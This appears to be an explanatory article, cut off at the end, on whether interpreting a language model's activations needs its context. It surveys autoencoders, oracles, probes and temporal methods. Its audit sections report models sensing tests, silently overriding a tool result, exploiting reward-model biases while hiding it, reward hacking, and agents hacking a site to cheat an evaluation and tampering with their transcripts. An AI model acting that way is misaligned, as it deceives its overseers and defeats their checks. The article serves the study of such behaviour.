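# Whether interpreting a language model's internal states requires its tools, retrieved documents and interaction history

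## What a model's internal state is and what surrounds it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To get from the input text to the next word, the network computes a very large set of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what the model is doing, such as which facts it has taken from a document or what it is about to write. The numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text form a vector called an activation.

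When a model answers one short question, the surrounding text is only a sentence or two, and whether the interpreter reads it hardly matters. But models now also work as agents. A program runs the model in a loop with tools such as search engines and databases, and adds each result to the text the model continues. A long run can accumulate hundreds of thousands of words of retrieved pages, tool outputs and earlier conversation. Researchers disagree about how much of this text an interpreter must have to say what an activation represents.

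### How a model computes an activation

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2-small as a running example. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers long in GPT-2-small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sums pass through a series of layers (12 in GPT-2-small). Each layer computes updates for every position and adds them to the vector already there. This running vector is called the residual stream. Researchers usually read activations from it because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, it is the only channel that carries results between parts of the network across layers and positions.

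A layer makes two updates. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, the two updates are

$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

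The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is the only step that mixes information between tokens, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position's vector. For position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query with only the keys at $t$ and earlier positions, converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values at those positions.

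Start from the token vectors and apply the two equations layer by layer, and only two ingredients remain:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(w_1,\dots,w_t;\,\theta)$$

The activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ is a fixed function $F_\ell$ of the model's weights $\theta$ and the tokens $w_1$ to $w_t$. Randomness enters only when the software draws the next token from the model's output probabilities, and the drawn token then becomes another input. Pakniyat proves that appending a token leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged at every layer.

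Because earlier positions never change, software can store their keys and values and reuse them for each new token. Pakniyat shows that these cached keys and values, together with the new token, give exactly the same prediction as processing the whole sequence again. The cache is therefore the model's internal state in the control theorist's sense. Interpretability researchers often use "internal state" for something much smaller, such as a single activation, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2-small. The cache has 18,432 numbers for every token (a key and a value of 768 numbers each, at 12 layers), or almost 19 million when all 1,024 positions are full. The activation at the latest token may summarize much of the cache, but the architecture doesn't require it to, since attention at the next token can still draw on every earlier position directly.

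### What stands in an agent's window

The context window is all the text that the model can attend to at a given step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts everything in a request toward it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), messages, tool definitions, tool results, documents and the model's own output. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains software for running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

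Suppose an online shop runs an assistant with two tools, one that fetches shop policy pages and one that looks up orders. A customer asks whether order 4417 has shipped.

| Step | Text that enters the window | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's instructions, the descriptions of both tools, the customer's question | A request for the policy page on shipping |
| 2 | That request, and the page, with its rule that an order counts as shipped once the carrier has scanned the parcel | A request for the record of order 4417 |
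| 3 | That request, and the record: label printed Monday, no carrier scan | A reply that the order has not shipped yet |

The earlier text stays in place at each step, so by step 3 the model is continuing from everything in the middle column. Hugging Face's *Tool use* notes that "A model cannot actually call the tool itself". The model only writes text, and outside code detects the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the history as text. In the guide's example, a weather function returns the number 22, and the code adds the string "22" to the chat.

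The formula for $F_\ell$ implies that activations on the policy page's tokens in this run cannot depend on the order record, because the record comes later. The activation on the last token before the reply can depend on both, and a correct reply needs both. If the page had counted an order as shipped once the shop printed a label, the same record would have made the opposite answer correct.

The formula has no term for the world outside the context window. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) represents the environment as a state $\mathcal{E}$ that changes by its own rule, $\mathcal{E}_{k+1} = f_{\text{env}}(\mathcal{E}_k, a_k)$, where $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$. The new state yields an observation, which becomes tokens. In a text-only model, documents, tool outputs and earlier turns affect later activations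 only through their tokens. The carrier may have scanned the parcel an hour ago and the database may not have caught up, or there may be no shop and a tester may have typed the record by hand. If the tokens are identical in these cases, the activations are too, and no method that reads activations can tell the cases apart. The model may well represent a guess about which case it is in, for instance that the exchange looks like a test, but it computes that guess from the same text.

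Much of the dispute depends on the difference between the words in the model's context window and facts about those words, such as where they came from and whether they are true. An interpreter may need the words of the order record to make sense of an activation without needing to know that they came from a database or that they are true. Their origin affects the activation only as far as the window marks it, for example with the token that opens a tool's turn, or the wording reveals it. Nothing in the window marks whether the words are true. To find out whether the shop misled its customer, an interpreter has to check the warehouse.

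The window can also differ from the transcript, the written record of the run. Models often write out reasoning before they reply, and according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's software removes earlier blocks of this reasoning before later turns. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers can also have the software clear old tool results in the middle of a run. If the shop's software cleared the policy page before step 3, the model would compute its remaining activations without the rule, except for anything it had already written about it. Someone who used the full transcript to interpret those activations would be using text that the model did not have.

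### What an interpreter wants to know, and from how much material

An interpreter might ask three questions about the activation on the last token before the reply. The first is what it represents, perhaps that the order has not shipped or that the customer will be disappointed. The second is what caused it. Candidates are the record, the policy page and parametric knowledge, which here is the model's general knowledge from training of how shops tend to answer. The third is what the activation will do, such as whether the model is about to offer a refund.

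An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. An activation can contain information that does not affect the model's output, so Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behavior related to it. Even a complete account of the model's computation is not enough to determine what happens next. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues stress in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that the same computation can lead to different outcomes depending on the environment at that moment. For example, if the model requests a refund, the payment service determines whether the refund is issued.

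Interpreters also differ in whether they have one activation, all the activations of a run, the text in the window, or the environment as well. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a method that passes one token's activation to a second language model, a method that passes it the activations of all the input's tokens, and a baseline that gives it only the input text.

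These amounts of material have no simple order from least to most informative. Anyone with both the text and the weights can recompute every activation, so the two together are at least as informative as the activations. For most commercial models, outsiders have only the text, and they cannot compute activations from it without the weights. The environment also includes things that never became tokens, such as the parcel itself or the policy pages the agent did not fetch. An interpretation tool may also need more material to build than to run. For example, researchers may need thousands of labeled texts to build a tool that takes a single vector as input.

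### The methods

Several methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space, so that the dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. Barez and colleagues regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. For the shop, they might collect activations from many past chats, label each by whether the record showed a carrier scan, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

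A *sparse autoencoder* is trained without labels to approximate an activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary $D$, so that $h \approx Dz$ with most entries of $z$ at zero. Training minimizes $\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually name each one by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active.

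An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one kind, the activation oracle, which answers a question about the activations in its prompt. Another kind writes a free-form description and is trained with a reward for descriptions from which a partner model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this design at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

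Researchers intervene on activations to find causes. In *activation patching*, they copy an activation from one run into the same place in another and measure the change in the output. They could run the shop example once with "no carrier scan" and once with "scanned Tuesday", then copy the activation on the last token before the reply from the second run into the first. If the assistant now answers that the order has shipped, that activation carries the difference. *Steering* replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha\phi$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, to test whether the direction $\phi$ affects behavior. Developers can also use steering to change behavior.

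*Resampling* edits the text rather than the activations. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a model's written reasoning at a chosen sentence, generated 100 continuations from that point, and compared how often each outcome followed with the original sentence and with a replacement. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to search agents: it deletes one retrieved document at one step, keeps everything before that step identical, and replays the rest. With the policy page deleted, the shop's assistant might go by the printed label and tell the customer that the parcel is on its way. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but after the edit the agent may make new tool calls, which the real environment or a copy of it must answer.

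### The views in dispute

One view is that an interpreter can read an activation alone. The verbalizer of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, takes in a single vector and none of the text that produced it. Another view is that the interpreter must also read the preceding text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) supports this by showing that the activations at earlier tokens account for much of the activation at a later one. Aghzal and colleagues argue for taking in the whole agent and its environment, because an agent's failures often develop over many steps and depend on how the environment responds. The last view is that the written record already contains most of the relevant information, and that what activations seem to reveal is often available from the input text. Li and colleagues found this on benchmarks that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers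 work.

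## The case for interpreting activations on their own

Researchers who interpret activations on their own accept that the context has shaped every activation they read. They claim that the interpreter does not also need the context, because once the model has computed $h_t^{(\ell)}$, a tool can recover what that vector represents from the vector alone.

The claim is easiest to defend for a concept that has the same direction in every conversation. Suppose $\phi^\top h$ is high whenever the activations of a shop's AI assistant represent that a parcel has not shipped, regardless of which customer is asking or how the policy page words the rule. The interpreter can then compute the score without reading the chat. There is some reason to expect such directions, because the model's weights are the same in every conversation and the MLP at each layer receives only the vector at its own position.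 If the model encoded "not shipped" differently in each chat, the MLP could not use it. Attention weakens this argument, because it lets the model also use information from earlier positions directly.

The practical reason to interpret activations on their own is that a transcript can leave things out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents may also alter the transcript. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Some of the models involved tried to tamper with their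 own transcripts, according to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a post by the interpretability company Goodfire.

A verbalizer, which describes a model's activations in words, may provide better evidence if it can't see the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if an investigator asks a model afterward whether it registered that it was in a test, the model could reread the whole transcript and combine clues that it had not combined while acting. A deceptive model might also lie. They speculate that a verbalizer given only a single vector would be less able to add inferences of its own.

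### How a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a second language model, the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's text. Both start as copies of the model under study (the target). If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in it. Training repeats four steps:

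1. The researchers run the target on a large body of text, record its activation $h$ at one token and one layer $\ell$, and scale it to length one.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's first $\ell$ layers, processes $z$. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts its activation at the last token into an estimate $\hat h$.
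4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2$.

Step 4 trains the reconstructor by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs sampled words, which training can't adjust by small amounts. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Each receives the reward $-\|h-\hat h\|_2^2$, and training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely.

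This reward doesn't require readable text. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers gave the verbalizer a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbalizer to produce these notes from the activation at the snippet's last token. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the reconstruction score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But the warm start trains the verbalizer to predict, from a vector, what another model would write about the preceding text, and Fraser-Taliente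 and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied.

They measure reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best lose about a fifth of the variance.

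### Readings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", which was the prompt's first plausible hint about the user's background. In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions named that language long before the model used it and almost never named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

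In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before it called the tool and was drawing on that earlier result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

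The activation readings most relevant to safety concern evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested. Tests are a poor guide to ordinary use if models behave better when tested. In one test, Opus 4.6 is given information that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it blackmails him. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion of a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

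To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, converted the activation at each one into a text description, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

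Because no one can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, the researchers varied how likely it should be to believe this and checked whether the rate changed accordingly. They had Claude rewrite test prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical spectrum into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise. They also steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and those on a matched control. Adding this difference raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

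This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that a rate of 20% does not mean the model was 20% sure it was being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright. The 50 tokens were a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and even descriptions of activations right beside an explicit statement of awareness did not mention a test. So a single activation can lack something the model has just written, and the result depends on which activations the interpreter picks.

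### Whether the checks needed the prompt

The researchers used the text in both cases, although the verbalizer did not. In the language case, they could tell that "Russian" came before any clue only because they had read the prompt. They then replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian. In the arithmetic case, they built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. The graph covered the whole exchange, including the question and the tool's reply, and showed that both the early result and the tool's output contributed to the final answer, with the early result contributing more.

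The researchers also found false alarms by reading the transcripts. The awareness measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions had not distinguished a model helping to design a test from a model taking one.

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated the name of a particular chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details, and claims that recur at several neighboring tokens over claims that appear once. An interpreter can apply both rules with activations alone. An interpreter can also delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims does more damage on average, but the effect is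 too noisy to show whether any one claim is true. The researchers had to compare claims with the source text to learn that the two rules work, and they compared only claims about the text. Claims that the model suspects a trick or plans to mislead a grader can't be checked this way.

For statements of that kind the best evidence comes from interventions. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break indicated that the model was going to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrots" became "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors:

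$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With strong enough steering, the rhyme with "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it succeeded only about half the time.

That edit inserted the word that then appeared in the output, so it may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers increased more than they did with a random direction. The description had evidently captured something that affected the choice. However, the behavior was fragile, and the experiment did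 not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The procedure also depended on the prompt. The researchers applied the change at the closing bracket of the reward formula, where they had found the model strongly encoded the reward, and the model had to process the prompt again for the change to have any effect.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

A harder test uses an auditor that does not already know the answer. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because the invented paper claimed that reward models prefer this. The auditor was an agent built on Claude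 Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and inspect its activations. It succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models.

Anthropic reports that an auditor with an autoencoder and no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, verbalized activations across the reply, and found descriptions that labeled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoder features detected chocolate in recipes but not its connection to reward models.

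Among the results for natural language autoencoders, this one best supports reading activations to find what a transcript omits. The invented paper did not appear in the conversation or in the autoencoder's training text. The target knew of it from its own training. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights also held some knowledge of the paper, and the experiment cannot fully separate what the activation contributed from what the verbalizer already knew. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the connection to reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not that connection. Most audits failed. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave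 them no further advantage.

### Activation oracles and their blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, the verbalizers that answer questions, in 2025. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) follows their method. The oracle is a copy of the subject model (the one under study) with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and software adds one activation from the subject's run at each placeholder. The oracle receives activations from a whole stretch of text, but none of the words. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, usually because they have the text that produced the activations.

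A question lets an investigator test a specific hypothesis, but it also gives the oracle a basis for guessing. An oracle asked whether the activations represent the user as Russian can produce a plausible yes without drawing much on the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle can also learn to leave something out. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to play a version of the word game Taboo. Each copy had a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and learned to work with it without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked them to name the secret. Oracles were especially bad at reading the copy they had trained on, although that training should have helped. The effect was clearest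 in copies that had trained only on the game and gave helpful clues. An oracle for the original Qwen model, which had no secret, named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

The activations still contained the word, since the oracle for the original model could find it. A linear probe on the failing oracles' internal layers also identified the word far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's additional weights from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the answer, which suggests that the oracle carried the word through its early layers and then failed to turn it into output. When one subject had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse.

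A likely explanation is that the secret left a trace throughout an oracle's training activations, but the training questions were unrelated to it, so the oracle could learn to ignore the trace. The experiments don't settle whether this is what happened. Reconstruction training has a similar weakness in principle. If every training activation contains the same component, the reconstructor can learn to add it regardless of the description, so having the verbalizer mention it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

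The study covers one fairly small model and five artificial secrets, so it is uncertain how often this happens elsewhere. Still, an auditor can't conclude that a concept is absent just because an oracle doesn't report it. The gap between 94% and 35% also suggests that auditors could address this problem without a transcript by reading the same activations with several oracles that learned from different models.

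### Fixed maps and directions

Verbalizers and oracles can invent things because they are language models. A fixed linear map has less capacity to do so. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces one called the Jacobian lens. For an activation at any token, the lens lists the words that it makes the model more likely to produce, at that point or later. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final layer $L$ at every position $s$ from $t$ onward, and average over positions and a thousand prompts $x$:

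$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,t,\,s\ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_s^{(L)}(x)}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}(x)}$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over contexts, it leaves out how any one context uses a concept and keeps the model's general tendency to express it. The same activation therefore gives the same list whatever text surrounds it.

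The lists contain words found in neither the prompt nor the reply. As one model read suspicious search results, the lens showed that the model had internally flagged them as a prompt injection, which is text planted to give a model unauthorized instructions. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, and removing those representations sometimes brought out hidden harmful behavior. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster of similar activations and giving little weight to clusters that produced poor readings.

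A linear probe for one concept takes even less compute, because it needs only a dot product per activation, and it can run while the agent works. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and many agent runs are far longer.

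Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. It studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire computed a direction for reward hacking as a difference in means, which is the average activation over simple synthetic pieces of code with reward hacking minus the average over pieces without it.

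To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. The direction came from code examples, so its response to prose about cheating is good evidence that it has a similar meaning in very different contexts. Goodfire also reports that the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it monitors the written reasoning. However, some probes fail as conversations grow, so success on new kinds of text does not guarantee success late in a long run.

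Goodfire counted copying a solution from memory among the hacks when the instructions were to solve the problem independently. The same copying would be legitimate under other instructions. A probe doesn't receive the instructions, so it can distinguish forbidden copying from permitted copying only if the activation already encodes the rule.

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and it tries to confirm their results independently before fully trusting them. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey thinks the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

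## The case for interpreting activations together with the preceding text

A sparse autoencoder processes each activation separately, so shuffling a document's activations would not change the features it finds in each one. Lubana and colleagues argue that this ignores structure the model depends on, because a text usually keeps to one topic, speaker or event for many words at a time. They think an interpreter should compare each activation with the earlier ones, to separate what the latest word added from what the context had already supplied.

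### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about neighboring tokens

Training adds up the reconstruction error $\|h_t - Dz_t\|_2^2$ and the penalty $\lambda\|z_t\|_1$ on the feature coefficients over all $T$ tokens of a text. Lubana and colleagues treat this as a search for the most probable coefficients given the activations. By Bayes' rule, the quantity to minimize is then $-\log P(h \mid z) - \log P(z)$. The squared error corresponds to the first term and the penalty to the second, so the penalty works as a prior, an expectation about the coefficients before seeing any data. Leaving out constants, that prior is

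$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t}\|z_t\|_1\Big)\;=\;\prod_{t}\exp\big(-\lambda\|z_t\|_1\big)$$

The exponential turns a sum over tokens into a product over tokens, so feature activations at different tokens are independent under the prior. Each factor has the same form, so the prior is also identical at every position. Suppose a "parcel" feature is active at one token of a shop's chat. Under this prior, the feature is no more likely than usual to be active at the next token, and the five-hundredth token should need no more features than the fifth. The proof covers four common kinds of sparse autoencoder, including TopK, which has no penalty but allows only a fixed number $K$ of active features at each token.

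In practice, the independence assumption does limited harm by itself. If neighboring activations are similar, the autoencoder usually gives them similar features, and the penalty is the same whether or not a feature repeats. The fixed number of features is a bigger problem. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations can vary locally in $K$ or more independent ways, an accurate autoencoder must assign different sets of features to some activations that are almost identical. An interpreter could then see features switch on and off when the model's state has barely changed.

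### What the measurements show

To test these assumptions, they took activations from two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at position $t$ by comparing different passages at that position:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(h_t^{\top} h_t')^2\big]}$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_t'$ are activations from two different passages, with each activation scaled to length one. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. The estimated $d_t$ rose steadily along the text, but stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the positions within each passage. They conclude that later activations contain more concepts, but that doesn't quite follow. The measure compares passages with one another, so it would also rise if every activation held a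 single concept and the passages became more varied as they went on.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The pattern of similarities changed with position in the text, so the statistics of activations are not the same throughout.

A weighted sum of the activations at 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in later activations. Chance would produce much less, since 500 random directions span only about an eighth of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space. However, the weights are fitted to the activation being approximated, so the 80% doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict later ones. An interpreter who has only the later activation already has this 80%, because it is part of that vector, but can't tell which part repeats earlier material and which part is new.

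### Separating the predictable part from the new part

*Temporal feature analysis*, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, makes this separation explicit:

$$h_t \approx D z_t^{\text{pred}} + D z_t^{\text{new}}$$

A learned attention step compares $h_t$ with the earlier activations and builds $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ as a weighted average of codes computed from them. The method subtracts $Dz_t^{\text{pred}}$ from $h_t$, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes the remainder as $z_t^{\text{new}}$. Only $z_t^{\text{new}}$ has to be sparse, so the independence assumption now applies only to that part. The researchers admit that the assumption may be wrong for that part too.

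The method was trained on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and reconstructed them about as accurately as sparse autoencoders did. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 64% to 66%. So the contribution from context is large but changes slowly, and most of what distinguishes one activation from another is in the new part.

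In 50 short stories that GPT-5 wrote with abrupt changes of event, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Sparse autoencoder codes instead mostly grouped tokens by the word itself, for example one "and" with another from elsewhere in the story.

Garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis and then force a correction, are a harder test. In "The old man the boat", "the old man" at first looks like a person. When "the boat" follows, the only possible verb is "man", meaning to crew, and its subject is "the old". The researchers grouped the tokens by how similar their codes were. The sparse autoencoder codes put "old" and "man" together, which suggested the wrong analysis, while the predictable codes linked the verb "man" to its object, "the boat".

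They repeated the comparison on 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both versions with the predictable codes, but changed a lot with sparse autoencoder codes.

What this reveals about the model is less clear. The model computes the activation at "man" before it reaches "the boat", so that activation cannot represent the correct analysis as settled. The link has to come from the later words' codes, which the attention step builds partly from earlier words, including "man". A code that averages over context would also change little when one word changes, whether or not the model had parsed the sentence. Lubana and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the predictable part to parse, and they list larger causal tests as future work.

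The method also works best in the middle layers. At layer 26 of Llama's 32, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. The researchers suspect that late layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next word, and they say ordinary sparse autoencoders may suit those layers. If so, the benefit of using earlier activations for interpretation depends on the layer.

### Words that take their places from the prompt

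Earlier text may change how a model represents a word such as "apple", as well as add information about topics and speakers to the activation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) presented evidence for this in *ICLR* (the title stands for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved at random from neighbor to neighbor and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words visited. The model had to continue the list with a neighbor of the last word.

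The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew, the plot of the 16 averages came to resemble the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings suggest. By layer 26 they were nearly opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

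To measure the arrangement, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, which falls as neighboring words move closer together:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|\bar h_i - \bar h_j\|^2$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and the researchers took this to mean that the model learned the structure first and then used it. Larger grids needed longer walks. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the result on the 16-word grid and found that the model gave valid neighbors about 90% of its probability after roughly 1,000 tokens.

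The old arrangement sometimes persisted alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the ordinary order still dominated the first two principal components, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

#### Whether the model uses the map

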